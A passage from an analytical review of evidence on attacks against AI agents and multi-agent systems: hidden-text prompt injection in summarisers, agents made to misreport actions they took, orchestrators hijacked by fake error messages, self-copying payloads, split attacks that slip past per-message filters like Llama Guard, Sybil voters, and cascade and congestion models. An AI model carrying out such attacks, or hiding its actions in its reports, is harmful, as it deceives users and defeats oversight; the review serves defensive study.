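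Most of the evidence covers only one or two of these links. Baek and colleagues found that, in the studies they selected, threats involving people and agents received less attention than attacks on prompts, memory and tools.

### False advice passed on to the user

Franklin and colleagues cite one report from the OECD's incident database as early evidence for this class. In that report, invisible text made AI summarisers repeat commands for running ransomware as if they were steps to fix a problem. But the description matches a proof of concept with no victim, carried out by the security company CloudSEK. CloudSEK hid instructions in a web page and ran it through Sider.ai, a commercial summariser, and a browser extension of its own. Both told the reader to run a command, which CloudSEK had made harmless.

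CloudSEK says most of the summaries contained only the planted steps, but it doesn't say how many times it ran the test. iTnews' *AI summarisers open to 'ClickFix' social engineering attacks* notes that the attack wasn't always effective, because some summaries mixed the steps with the page's real content.

CloudSEK argues that people would trust instructions from an assistant more than instructions from a stranger, but its test had no participants, so nobody followed the steps. The example page was about nerve signals and the immune system, and someone who asked for a summary of it might well have been suspicious when told to paste a command into Windows. The test is therefore a proof of concept for the first two links only.

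False advice is probably harder to doubt when it answers the question the person asked. OECD's *Google AI Overviews Directs Users to Scam Phone Numbers* (2025) reports that Google's AI search summaries repeatedly showed fraudulent customer-service numbers, and that people called them and reported losing money. A second OECD entry, *Google AI Overviews Reduce Publisher Traffic and Enable Fraud* (2025), adds that scammers exploited ChatGPT in the same way.

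These cases come closest to the whole chain because people acted on the false output and were harmed, but they were looking something up, not supervising an agent's work. The second entry lists prompt injection as the cause, but a scammer may only have needed to publish a false number where the systems would find it. Both entries are machine-written, and the same database recorded payments in Zscaler's sandbox as real losses, so the entries are weak evidence of the cause and of how much people lost.

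### Misleading accounts of the agent's work

People who supervise an agent often check its description of its work instead of the work itself. ReversingLabs, a security company, describes a laboratory test in which researchers at Forcepoint X-Labs used hidden text to alter the summary of an email. The summary gave the reader no sign of tampering. Forcepoint tested only one summariser, which had no protective software, so the result shows that such deception is possible but not how often it would work on a commercial product.

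The competition run by Dziemian and colleagues tested misreporting more directly. In one scenario, the user asks a shopping assistant to post a five-star review. The planted instructions are to post a one-star review instead and report that the five-star review is online. An automated judge decided whether the assistant's reply hid the harmful action. Gemini 2.5 Pro's replies hid it about half the time.

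An attacker can therefore make an agent both misbehave and misreport what it did. But no user read these replies, and a reply that satisfies an automated judge might not satisfy a person. The user could also look at the shop's website and see one star, whereas the bookkeeper would find it harder to check a claim that a file went to the firm's own backup service.

### Do people notice that their agent has been hijacked?

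*Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest relevant experiment among these studies, with 303 people recruited online. Each person did three of nine tasks with an agent that the researchers had attacked. In one task, the participant chose a job candidate after a hidden note in a CV had biased the agent's ranking. In another, a tampered tool inflated the price of a competitor's travel option. Afterwards, the researchers asked whether anything in the agent's output had seemed unusual or questionable, and counted both "yes" and "unsure" as noticing. In earlier checks with GPT-4o, the attacks had worked 98.9% of the time, so nearly all participants should have faced a hijacked agent.

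Participants saw one of three kinds of warning. They noticed something wrong 8.6% of the time with a single notice at the start, 20% with a reminder beside every reply, and 25% with an alert that interrupted the work when the agent's output looked suspicious. Fewer could describe the attack correctly, 2.7% with the notice and 17.2% with the alerts.

Li and colleagues present the 8.6% as a share of participants, but their figures fit a share of tasks (47 of 549). Of the 303 participants, 85 (28%) noticed something at least once. The group sizes also differ between the paper's text, which gives about 100 people for each warning, and its tables, which give 183, 60 and 60. The numbers in the tables fit the other results better.

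The stronger warnings probably helped, since 8.6% is too far below both 20% and 25% to be due to chance, though the difference between 20% and 25% could easily be chance. Every group got some warning, but only 24% of people who got the opening notice said they had seen it, so that group was close to unwarned. A bigger problem is that every task contained an attack, so the study can't show how many people would have called an honest agent's output questionable. Some of those who saw an alert may also have been reporting the alert itself, although that doesn't explain the rise in correct descriptions as well.

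Alerts helped most when the output was easy to check. They raised the share of people who noticed the attack from 6.3% to 40% for cover letters and from 9.8% to 50% for web searches, but only from 7.9% to 15% for travel bookings and from 9.3% to 15% for email. But people who saw reminders or alerts and still missed the attack often trusted the agent more afterwards, because they took the warnings as a sign that the system was well protected.

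Knowing a task was risky didn't help participants much either. They rated the consequences of the attack on a medical report as the most severe, at 4.33 out of 5, but noticed it only 7.3% of the time. Li and colleagues also report an "expert's paradox", in which technical professionals noticed less than other users. With the opening notice, the rates were 6.8% for technical professionals and 9.6% for other users, a difference that could be due to chance.

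The study measured whether people noticed an attack, not whether they would have approved the agent's actions. Someone who saw nothing wrong with the biased ranking may still have picked the best candidate. In the email task, the agent sent out private information and deleted the evidence without asking for the user's approval.

In *The Obvious Invisible Threat* (2025), people watched agents operate graphical interfaces under six types of attack. Their willingness to delegate such tasks didn't change significantly afterwards, possibly because they hadn't noticed the attacks. But people who are willing to delegate a task in general may still reject a particular request.

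### How well do people check plausible work?

Some attacks would leave the person supervising the agent with finished work that looks correct. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested how well people find faults in such work, though the experiment involved no attacker. Each of the 36 participants did six Python tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks, the agent's code contained a fault but passed the automatic checks. In another two, the checks failed and a comment pointed out the problem. In the remaining two, the code was correct. The researchers had told participants that passing the checks didn't guarantee correct code.

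Participants found and fixed 28 (39%) of the 71 hidden faults for which there were results. In 34 of the 43 cases where they failed, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the fault and 5.8 minutes on the others, though some of the extra time must have gone into fixing it.

Programming skill seemed to help. Beginners fixed 16.7% of the hidden faults and advanced programmers fixed 57.1%, but there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. This result is a reason to doubt the "expert's paradox", which suggests that expertise generally makes people worse supervisors. Experience with AI agents made no clear difference.

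A visible failure may make people more careful, but only briefly. When a hidden fault came in the task right after a visible failure, participants fixed it in 12 of 24 cases. When one correct task came in between, they fixed it in 1 of 11. The samples are small and the tasks varied in difficulty, although the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for difficulty. A hijacked agent may do most of its work correctly, which would give its user few reminders to be careful.

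Participants might have caught fewer faults if an attacker had chosen them. The share they fixed ranged from 8% to 75% depending on the task, and an attacker would prefer faults that people tend to miss. But participants had less at stake than the bookkeeper would have with her own firm's client list. Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 other people, some of whom said they checked AI output more carefully when the task was important.

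### How often do people approve an agent's requests?

Claude Code used to ask for approval by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says this leads to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, users approve 97% of these requests. Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion* cites an earlier Anthropic figure of 93% and argues that many of the approvals aren't meaningful reviews.

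A high approval rate is poor evidence of inattention, because most requests are probably safe. If an agent makes 1,000 requests, 10 of them dangerous, and the user rejects 30, the approval rate is 97% whether those rejections include all of the dangerous requests or none.

Anthropic's test of dangerous commands is more informative. In a post about the change of default, Hyrax reports that human testers blocked 143 of 1,053 such commands (13.6%), while Anthropic's automatic classifier blocked 937 of them (89%). The testers blocked about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. The classifier's rate stayed flat, so the later commands were probably no harder to recognise, and fatigue is a good explanation for the testers' decline.

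Anthropic ran this test on its own product and used the results to justify changing it. The test measured only the person's decision, not how often an attacker could get an agent to request a dangerous command or how well the classifier would resist an attack designed to fool it. The Friendly Fire attack worked on coding agents that approved their own commands.

People may pay more attention to larger decisions. Hyrax reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes, and infers that users read plans carefully but approve individual requests with little scrutiny. That is plausible, but a user may reject a plan because it is inefficient or based on a misunderstanding of the task, so the 39% doesn't show that users would spot a malicious plan.

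According to Anthropic's figures, people tire of the requests an agent makes in its ordinary work. An attacker could exploit that fatigue, or add to it by making the agent send extra requests. Franklin and colleagues say future attackers may try to cause fatigue deliberately, but they cite no experiment in which such an attack succeeded.

### Evidence from older automation and from persuasion

Psychologists studied how people supervise machines long before language models existed. Franklin and colleagues take their definition of automation bias from a 2012 review by Goddard and colleagues in a medical informatics journal. The review distinguishes two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice, as when a doctor prescribes the wrong drug because the software recommended it. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the machine gave no advice, as when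 a pilot misses a fault that set off no warning. Dissanayake and colleagues cite Bainbridge's work on the "ironies of automation". When a machine takes over routine work, its supervisor gets less of the practice needed to step in when the machine fails.

The testers blocked fewer commands late in a session. This resembles alarm fatigue in hospitals, where staff who hear many false alarms from patient monitors may respond more slowly to a real one.

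These findings make it more plausible that a person would accept a hijacked agent's advice or approve its requests. They don't show whether an attacker can hijack the agent or control what it presents, because the errors and alarms came from ordinary faults. The comparison could also understate or overstate the risk. An attacker can choose a convincing error, which a faulty monitor can't do. But doctors and pilots often work under time pressure, while the bookkeeper could leave a request until the afternoon.

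Research on persuasion has a similar limit. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) report in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI systems were more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. An attacker who could use that ability might get a person to approve something they would otherwise have refused. But the AI systems in that research were assigned to persuade people. An attacker would have to get someone else's assistant to argue for the attacker's goal, perhaps by sending it a single email, and the assistant might refuse or argue badly. Someone who donates to a charity also knows they are being asked for money, whereas the bookkeeper would think she was approving a backup.

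### Does human approval still stop attacks?

Defenders of human approval can point out that even a weak check gives the person several chances to stop an attack that needs several approvals. If an attack needs four dangerous commands and the person has an independent 13.6% chance of blocking each, the chance of blocking at least one is 1 − 0.864⁴, or about 44%. At the 5% rate seen late in sessions, that chance falls to about 19%.

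Both figures are probably too high, because someone who has approved the first command may be more likely to approve the next. The advantage also reverses if the attack needs only one approval and the agent can ask again after a refusal. Approval doesn't help with actions that agents take without it, such as market trades made too fast for a person to review.

To measure how much approval helps, researchers would have to test the whole attack in one experiment. Multiplying rates from separate studies doesn't work, because each step affects the next. For example, a planted instruction that hijacks an agent easily might also make it produce a strange request that most people would refuse. Researchers could plant instructions in an agent's email, randomly assign users to approve its actions or let it work alone, and compare how often the attacker's goal is reached. Some users would also need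 to work with an agent that hasn't been attacked, to check that they aren't stopping attacks simply by refusing everything, including legitimate requests.

Two existing designs contain parts of such an experiment. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes a preregistered study of people talking to a manipulative AI, with four versions of a warning system and a control group without warnings. The study measures how often people flag manipulation and, separately, how often they choose the option the AI is steering them towards. The second measure matters more for attacks, because a person can feel uneasy about a request and still approve it.

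In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), the same people did eight tasks alone on manipulative websites and eight while overseeing Operator, OpenAI's browser agent, so their handling of manipulation on their own and as supervisors can be compared. They did not know what the study was about. An experiment on approval would also have to run longer than most of these studies. Anthropic's testers were at their worst after 50 requests, while participants did three tasks for Li and colleagues and six for Dissanayake and colleagues.

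## Can one compromised or fake agent mislead the others?

The bookkeeper relies on her assistant's account of its work. If the assistant is a group of agents, they also rely on one another's accounts, so an attacker who deceives one agent may influence the others without writing to them.

### Why agents trust one another's output

Suppose the firm replaces her assistant with an orchestrator and three helpers, one that reads mail, one that opens files and one that runs programs. When she asks about Harlow Paper's latest invoice, the orchestrator sends the mail helper to find it, reads the helper's report and decides what to do next. The stranger can write only to the inbox, but the mail helper's report enters the orchestrator's context as another agent's work, and it may not show which parts came from the stranger's email.

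*Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov, 2025) distinguishes the data that agents pass on from metadata, such as status reports, error messages and progress updates. An orchestrator uses metadata to choose its next step. If a helper agent reports that a file won't open, a useful orchestrator tries another way to open it. An attacker who can fake an error message can therefore influence the orchestrator, even if it would ignore an explicit command from an unknown source.

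Truong-Le and colleagues note that one agent's compromised output can become another agent's instruction or evidence. All 18 multi-agent attacks in their review spread from agent to agent, though they point out that this is partly due to how they defined the class.

### Hijacking through the orchestrator

Triedman and colleagues tested fake error messages on three open-source frameworks for building groups of agents: AutoGen, Crew AI and MetaGPT. In the simplest version, the user asks to see a file that contains malicious code and a false error message, according to which the file opens only when run as a program. The agent that reads files passes the message to the orchestrator, which tells the agent that runs code to run the file. The code then gives the attacker remote control of the computer.

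In the main test, the user sent the agents to a web page that led them to download a malicious file. The researchers had altered the code-running agent to record a success and stop just before running the payload. The table gives the attack success rates, each based on about 60 trials covering two wordings of the user's request and three fake error messages.

| Framework and method of coordination | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemini 1.5 Flash |
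|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGen, Magentic-One | 58% | 88% | 88% | 33% |
| AutoGen, Selector | 65% | 98% | 78% | 38% |
| AutoGen, Round-Robin | 73% | 100% | 73% | 60% |
| Crew AI | 62% | 43% | not tested | not tested |
| MetaGPT | 90% | 88% | 14% | 2% |

Franklin and colleagues cite these experiments for success rates of "58–90% depending on the orchestrator", which matches the figures for GPT-4o alone. Across all four models, the rates range from 2% to 100%. Triedman and colleagues report averages across the models of 45% to 64%, but a simple average of the figures in each row gives 49% to 77%. Their main finding doesn't depend on which averages are right.

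Comparing the attack with a direct request from the user gives a better guide to the danger. When the user asked for the malicious action directly, systems running on GPT-4o refused 72% of the time and never carried it out. They went along with the attack in 58% to 90% of trials when the need to run the code appeared in a status report. The contrast was weaker for the Gemini models, which never refused the direct request and carried it out about 40% of the time.

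Three older templates for indirect prompt injection succeeded at most 1% of the time, and a fake error message worked far better, but the systems may still be vulnerable to other injections. The attack fits the usual definition of indirect prompt injection because the instruction to run the file is planted in content, although Triedman and colleagues conclude that it is a new kind of threat, distinct from prompt injection.

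The attack didn't depend on an orchestrator's bad judgement either. It succeeded 60% to 100% of the time in AutoGen's Round-Robin setting, where no orchestrator chooses the next agent. The agents take turns in a fixed order and see part of the shared history.

Some agents recognised the danger without stopping the attack. In one AutoGen run, the coding agent refused to produce malicious code. The file agent then wrote some of its own, with a comment warning against running it, and a third agent ran it. In several Crew AI runs, the coding agent put warnings in the code but reported success to the orchestrator, which told it to go ahead. These cases support the argument in *From Thinker to Society* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) that fixing weaknesses in single agents can't remove all the risks of connecting them. But they are individual transcripts, so they don't show how often one agent's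 refusal fails to protect the group.

The success rates come from four 2024 models, and fixed payloads that worked on models of that period had largely stopped working on new frontier models by mid-2025. These tests can't show whether fake error messages have also lost their effect. The attack succeeded less often when it needed more steps. On Crew AI with GPT-4o throughout, a web page got the system to run the malicious code 62% of the time, but to collect personal data and send it to the attacker only 27% of the time.

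### Can an attacker have new agents created to order?

Franklin and colleagues cite the same experiments as early evidence for a narrower attack, in which planted text makes an orchestrator create an agent that works for the attacker. In their example, a file in a software project contains instructions for the orchestrator to start a "critic" agent to review the code, along with the critic's own instructions. The critic may then vote to approve malicious code.

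Every agent in the systems Triedman and colleagues tested existed before the attack began, and the attack changed which agent acted next and what that agent did. Their results support the claim that planted text can redirect an orchestrator's delegation. They didn't test whether an orchestrator would give a new agent a stranger's instructions, or whether that agent would follow them.

An orchestrator that will run a stranger's program might also start a stranger's agent, because starting a helper looks like a more ordinary step. To test this, researchers would need a system that creates agents during a task. They would count how often a new agent received the attacker's instructions, and how often it then did something harmful that the existing agents would not have done. Franklin and colleagues call for further work on how attackers could get such agents started.

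### Payloads that copy themselves

An attack on one agent can reach many others if the payload gets each agent to pass it on. Such a self-replicating payload contains two instructions, one to do something harmful and one to include the whole payload in the agent's own output. If the bookkeeper's assistant follows both, it might leak the client list and add the payload to its reply to Harlow Paper. Harlow's assistant then reads the reply and may do the same when it writes to Harlow's other customers.

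Two studies from 2024 tested whether one compromised agent can mislead others, and Triedman and colleagues summarise both. Cohen and colleagues simulated a company's email system in which every mail client had a language model that searched stored messages before writing. Their payload, which copied itself into outgoing messages, caused a chain of assistants to give away confidential data, but its effectiveness depended on the model and on how the search worked. They also built a filter that compares each outgoing message with earlier ones in the conversation, because a payload that copies itself makes them unusually similar.

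In "Prompt Infection", Lee and Tiwari studied payloads that pass between agents working on the same task. Agents running on GPT-4o took harmful actions, such as leaking data and producing scams or malware, more than 80% of the time.

A payload with a high success rate inside one system may still not spread widely. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each hijacked assistant sends 20 messages containing the payload, that other assistants read 10% of them, and that 30% of those readers copy the payload into their own mail. Each hijacked assistant then hijacks 20 × 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.6 others on average, so the chain soon ends. If the assistants read 20% of the messages, the average rises to 1.2 and the payload can keep spreading. The email study and "Prompt Infection" show that payloads can copy themselves between agents in artificial settings, but not that each hijacked assistant would hijack more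 than one other on average in real correspondence.

### When does an infection grow or die out?

*Agent Smith* (Gu, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) calculates the threshold for a particular pattern of contact and simulates that pattern with up to one million agents. The agents all ran on LLaVA-1.5, an open model that processes images and text, but had different names, genders and personalities. Each kept a record of recent chats and an album of recent images.

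In every round, the software paired the agents at random, one to ask a question and the other to answer. The questioner made a plan, retrieved the image from its album that best matched the plan, and sent it with a question. The answerer replied and saved the image in its own album. The attacker's only action was to put one specially altered image into one agent's album.

The image could spread only if the questioner's search selected it whatever the plan was, and if it made the questioner ask a harmful question and the answerer give a harmful answer. The answerer also saved the image and could pass it on in a later round. In the simulation with one million agents, almost all were infected after 27 to 31 rounds.

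Gu and colleagues describe the spread with two probabilities. If a questioner carries the image and the answerer doesn't, the answerer picks it up with probability *β*. Each carrier loses the image in a given round with probability *γ*, for example because newer images have pushed it out of the album. If *c* is the share of agents carrying the image, then

d*c*/d*t* = *βc*(1 − *c*)/2 − *γc*.

The first term is the rate of new infections. An infection can occur only when a carrier asks the question and a clean agent answers it. This happens in a share *c*(1 − *c*) of the pairs, and there are half as many pairs as agents. The second term is the rate of recovery.

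At the start, nearly every agent is clean, so each carrier infects about *β*/2 others per round. The infection grows if this exceeds *γ*, meaning *β* > 2*γ*, and the share of carriers then levels off at 1 − 2*γ*/*β*. If *β* ≤ 2*γ*, the infection dies out. With *β* = 0.6 and *γ* = 0.2, the image ends up in a third of the albums. A filter that cut *β* to 0.4 would eventually eliminate it, despite still missing the image in many chats.

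This result qualifies the argument that fixing individual agents isn't enough. Making each agent somewhat harder to infect, or quicker to recover, can protect the whole population if *β* is then no more than 2*γ*. Gu and colleagues left the design of a practical defence that achieves this as an open problem.

In the model, a large population offers little protection because the number of rounds an infection takes to spread grows with the logarithm of the number of agents. If *β* = 1 and *γ* = 0, infecting a billion agents takes only about 14 more rounds than infecting a million.

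The exact number of rounds is less certain. Under the same ideal conditions, the formula gives about 37 rounds for an image to spread from one agent to 99% of a million. The simulation was faster, so the condition for growth is more useful than the figure of 27 to 31 rounds.

The simulated world also made it easier for the image to spread. Every agent used the same model, so an image that worked on one was likely to work on all of them. Each agent also met a new random partner every round, while the bookkeeper's assistant would mostly write to the same few suppliers and customers. In such a small circle, an infection soon runs out of new agents to reach. Most importantly, the simulated agents had to show one another pictures in every chat, which few assistants do. The experiment used a real model in an invented society, so its results apply to real agents only as far as those agents mix and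 share content in similar ways.

### Attacks split into harmless-looking parts

A filter that checks every message may still miss an attack that is split into fragments, because no single message contains all of it. The fragments might sit in separate web pages, emails and calendar notes. Franklin and colleagues call this kind of attack "more hypothetical".

*Conjunctive Prompt Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Arif, Lou and Zheng, 2026) tested a related attack on groups of agents. A central agent divided the user's request into parts and sent each part to a specialist, such as one for flights or one for account details. The attacker tampered with one specialist's standing instructions and put a harmless-looking phrase, the key, into the user's request. The attack could work only if the part containing the key reached the compromised specialist.

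The team tested three arrangements of agents: a star, in which the central agent contacts every specialist directly; a chain; and a branching network without loops. Without tuning, the attack's average success rate was 23% to 33%, depending on which of three small open models the agents used. The team then used software to choose where to put the key and the altered instructions, and how strongly the key drew a request towards the compromised specialist. This raised the averages to between 60% and 65%, with success rates in individual arrangements ranging from 30% to 100%.

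Tuning also made the attack harder to detect. Several versions of Llama Guard, a family of models that screen text for harmful content, caught some untuned attacks but did much worse against the tuned ones. Arif and colleagues explain that these filters examine messages one at a time, whereas the attack depends on two pieces being combined.

But the altered instructions may not have been as harmless on their own as Arif and colleagues claim. They write that false activations stayed near zero, yet their results include a rate of 0.5 for one Mistral-7B configuration with the altered instructions and no key. If an attack activates half the time without the key, a defender has a good chance of exposing it by testing the specialist alone.

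The attacker in this experiment also had a great deal of control, including over the user's entire request. The paper assumes that the attacker can't change how the system assigns work, but the software tuned, among other quantities, how strongly the key influenced that assignment. A real attacker might not find a phrase with such a strong influence. The routing system was a simple formula, and Arif and colleagues warn that their results don't describe any particular product. An attack counted as successful when the compromised agent printed an agreed marker, so the experiment measured activation rather than harm.

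These results make split attacks less hypothetical by showing two pieces combining in a multi-agent system. They don't confirm the version Franklin and colleagues describe, because the attacker in this experiment has already corrupted one of the agents, while theirs only publishes content and waits for agents to find it. To test their version, researchers would have to put the pieces in separate emails and pages, let uncompromised agents find them, and check whether the combined text changes what the agents do.

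### Fake agents in a group decision

If a group of agents decides by discussion or vote and anyone can add agents to it, a Sybil attacker can join under several names without compromising anyone else's agent. According to Franklin and colleagues, Cui and Du (2025) found evidence that simulated fake agents can pass as independent voices and push the group towards a wrong consensus.

This could happen because the fakes add their own votes and may also change how the honest agents vote. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that five honest agents each have an independent 80% chance of choosing the right supplier. A majority of the five will be right about 94% of the time. If two fakes join and always vote for the wrong supplier, the right one needs four of the five honest votes, and its chance of winning falls to 74%. If the fakes' arguments also reduce each honest agent's accuracy to 60%,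 the chance falls to 34%.

Only the second effect depends on language models. Cui and Du's attack exploits the models' tendency to conform, which a count of votes alone would miss. Franklin and colleagues don't give the size of the group or how far its answers moved, so their account supports the claim that fake agents can sway a group but not any estimate of how many an attacker needs.

They also cite attacks on navigation apps in which fake "ghost riders" sent false traffic data and steered drivers into a jam. Those attacks show that many false identities can mislead a system that pools reports. The attacks aren't evidence about conformity, because the apps weren't groups of language models responding to one another.

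The two effects call for different defences. Checking who controls each agent would stop one person from casting seven votes, but a single persuasive agent could still mislead the others. Having each agent record its answer before reading anyone else's would limit that agent's influence. The group would also lose some of the benefit of discussion, since an agent with better information couldn't correct the rest before they voted.

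### What happens outside simulations?

Less is known about agents in real use. A separate exploratory study, also titled *Agents of Chaos* but by Natalie Shapira and colleagues, came closer to real use than the simulations did. The researchers attacked agents that had lasting memories, email accounts and access to the chat service Discord in a live laboratory environment. A live test can uncover failures that simulations leave out, but an exploratory study isn't designed to measure how often they occur.

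The clearest real case is the cryptocurrency theft of May 4, 2026, in which Grok translated a stranger's message and Bankrbot treated the translation as an order from the wallet's owner. The thief didn't need to take control of either bot. The case supports the basic claim that one agent's output can become another's instruction, though it involved only two bots and nothing that copied itself.

Bankr's remedy was a rule against acting on Grok's replies. The rule depends only on who sent the order, so Bankrbot doesn't have to recognise a malicious message. The bookkeeper's orchestrator couldn't adopt the same rule, because it would have to ignore its own helpers. It could, however, track which reports draw on outside mail, and ordinary software could prevent those reports from leading to a payment or a new program without the bookkeeper's approval. The helpers would have to preserve that record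 whenever they summarised or passed on a message, because a report that lost it would look trusted again.

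## Can an attacker make many agents fail together?

Rules about which senders to trust do little against an attack that doesn't hijack any agents. Suppose someone publishes a convincing but false notice that Harlow Paper is about to close. The bookkeeper's assistant reads it and orders three months of paper from the next cheapest supplier, which is what she would want if the notice were true. Within the hour, the assistants of Harlow's 2,000 other customers do the same. The second supplier runs out of paper, and Harlow loses most of its trade. Each assistant acted sensibly on the information it had, but the harm came from all of them acting at once.

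Congestion, cascades and tacit collusion, three of the systemic attacks described earlier, work this way. Franklin and colleagues call the attacker's role adversarial mechanism design, because the attacker arranges the information around the agents so that their own incentives lead to a bad result.

### Congestion

Suppose 100 agents each route one car along either a northern or a southern road, and a road jams if it gets more than 60 cars. If the agents choose independently and at random, each road gets 50 cars on average, with a standard deviation of 5, and one of them jams only about 3.5% of the time. If all 100 agents follow a false report that the northern road is slow, the southern road always jams.

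The attacker doesn't need every agent to follow the report. The table shows what happens if some do and the rest keep choosing at random.

| Agents that follow the report | Chance that a road jams |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3.5% |
| 10 | 12% |
| 20 | 46% |
| 30 | 86% |
| 40 | 99% |

With 20 followers, the southern road gets those 20 cars plus about half of the other 80, which brings it to its limit. The attack can therefore work even if most agents ignore the report or never see it.

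This calculation assumes that the agents choose at the same moment. If they choose one after another and can see how full each road is, the later ones will go north as the southern road fills up. A congestion attack therefore needs agents that decide almost simultaneously or rely on slightly outdated information.

Congestion can also happen without an attacker. Franklin and colleagues cite experiments in which programs that learned by trial and error kept crowding the most rewarding option. They stopped only when researchers took countermeasures, such as scoring each program on how much its choice helped or hurt the whole group. The experiments make it plausible that AI agents would do the same, but the programs were not language models and no outsider was trying to mislead them. Franklin and colleagues also cite work by Blumenkamp and Prorok (2021) in which hostile messages led unwitting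 agents to converge on a harmful outcome. That is closer to an attack, but it didn't use language models either.

### Fake traffic jams on a real service

The closest real demonstration of a congestion attack targeted Waze, a navigation app that estimates traffic from the positions drivers' phones report and directs drivers around jams. In *Exploiting Social Navigation*, Ben Sinai, Partush and colleagues (2014) ran copies of the app on a single computer and fed them false positions, so Waze counted cars that did not exist.

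Their first attempts failed. Waze showed no jam when the fake cars stood still, perhaps because it treated them as drivers who had just started the app. Slow cars didn't work either. The team was testing on a university campus in Haifa, where traffic is always slow, and Waze seemed to compare current speeds with earlier ones. The attack worked once 15 fake cars had driven at 70 km/h for 20 minutes before slowing to a crawl. Waze then showed a jam and changed its suggested route from a 1.5 km drive taking 3 minutes to a 1.6 km drive taking 4 minutes. The jam stayed on the map for about 20 minutes after the cars stopped driving.

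Wang, Wang and colleagues (2015), in *Defending against Sybil Devices in Crowdsourced Mapping Services*, found that one slow fake car was enough on an empty road. They got the same result on 18 more roads in five US states and British Columbia. On a busier road, real drivers also report their speeds, so the attacker has to outvote them. By sending different numbers of slow and fast fake cars down the same road, the team inferred how Waze combined the reports:

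*S* = (*VM* + *Am*) / (*M* + *m*)

Here *S* is the speed Waze shows, *M* and *V* are the number of cars in the larger group and their speed, *m* is the number of cars in the smaller group, and *A* is the average speed of all the cars. Suppose three fake cars drive at 10 mph on a highway where two real ones drive at 65 mph. Then *A* is 32 mph, and *S* is (10 × 3 + 32 × 2) / 5, or 18.8 mph. Waze showed a jam on a highway when *S* was below 40 mph, so the attack works. With two fake cars and three real ones, *S* is 56.2 mph and no jam appears. At these speeds, the attack works whenever most of the cars are fake.

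That majority was easy to get, because a simple script could register 1,000 accounts in a day. Fake cars could also keep a jam on the map. In a 50-minute test, three slow cars looped back every ten minutes, and the jam remained even though two other simulated cars kept passing at normal speed.

Neither team herded drivers into one place or caused "gridlock on demand", although Franklin and colleagues cite both teams' work as showing that attackers can. Ben Sinai and colleagues changed one suggested route by 100 metres. Wang and colleagues chose empty roads in the early morning and ended two tests because real users were nearby. Their caution was justified, but as a result nobody observed enough real drivers taking the same detour to block it, which would have made the failure systemic. A jam on the detour would also have shown up in Waze's own data, and Waze might then have sent later drivers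 another way.

The studies are still strong evidence that a few fake participants could change the advice of a live commercial service, but the same attack may not work today. Wang and colleagues report in *Ghost Riders* (2018), the journal version of their paper, that they told Google and Waze about their findings and that this led to significant security improvements.

The evidence from Waze applies to AI agents only by analogy. Waze combines all its reports into one picture of the traffic, so anyone who distorts that picture reaches every driver on the affected road. Separate agents would each have to find the same false report, believe it and respond in the same way, which depends on how alike they are. The best defence may not work for agents either. Wang and colleagues proposed having phones record when they come close to one another. Fake cars never meet real ones, so they would stand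 out as a cluster with few links to everyone else. The bookkeeper's assistant has no physical location, so it couldn't use this method to prove that it is genuine.

### How one reaction leads to others

In a cascade, the attacker's signal needs to move only a few agents directly. Suppose a false report leads one agent to sell some shares. The sale lowers the price slightly, and other agents sell because the price has fallen. If each sale triggers *n* further sales on average, the expected total, including the first, is

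1 + *n* + *n*² + *n*³ + … = 1 / (1 − *n*).

*n* is called the branching ratio. The expected total is 2 sales when *n* is 0.5, 10 when *n* is 0.9 and 100 when *n* is 0.99. If *n* is 1 or more, the sum has no limit, and the selling continues until something outside the formula stops it, such as a trading halt or having nothing left to sell.

The attacker supplies only the first sale, and the branching ratio *n* depends on the other traders. The same false report might therefore have no effect in a calm market but a large effect in a fragile one, so an attacker who can recognise a fragile market has good reason to wait for one. Small changes in the ratio also matter much more when it is high. Raising *n* from 0.5 to 0.6 adds half a sale to the expected total, while raising it from 0.9 to 0.95 adds ten.

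The number of sales can vary widely around the average of ten. If sales trigger one another independently and at random (with a Poisson distribution), 41% of first sales trigger no others when *n* is 0.9, while a few start very long chains. One failed attempt is therefore weak evidence that a market is safe. The formula also treats *n* as fixed, whereas in a real crash it may rise as falling prices frighten more traders.

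Franklin and colleagues cite studies of financial markets in which trades set off more trades in this way. They also cite the simulation by Gu and colleagues, in which an altered image spread through almost a million agents. The simulation is evidence about a different kind of cascade, because the image made every agent that received it misbehave. It doesn't show that sensible reactions by uncompromised agents would build on one another.

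### The Flash Crash of May 6, 2010

The best-documented cascade among automated traders happened in the US markets on the afternoon of May 6, 2010. The Dow Jones index fell nearly 1,000 points, briefly erasing about $1 trillion in market value, according to CNNMoney (2010). The official account is *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings* (2010), by the staffs of the CFTC and SEC, which regulate US futures and stock markets. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues quote it at length in *The Flash Crash* and add their own analysis of the trading records.

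Prices were already volatile that day, and there were fewer buyers than usual. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts (futures on the S&P 500 stock index), worth about $4.1 billion, to protect shares it already owned against a fall in price. It set its program to target a selling rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price and however long the sale took.

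That rule created a feedback loop. As *Positive Feedback and the Flash Crash* (2010) explains, the program's own sales increased the trading volume, which made the program sell faster. The loop's potential strength can be roughly measured by its branching ratio, the number of further contracts the program sells in response to each one it sells. If each sale leads to *m* contracts of trading in the next minute, the ratio is 0.09*m*. It is 0.45 if *m* is 5, and 0.9 if traders pass contracts on so quickly that *m* reaches 10. These values of *m* are invented, but Franklin and colleagues describe a "hot-potato" effect in which high-frequency traders rapidly passed contracts among themselves.

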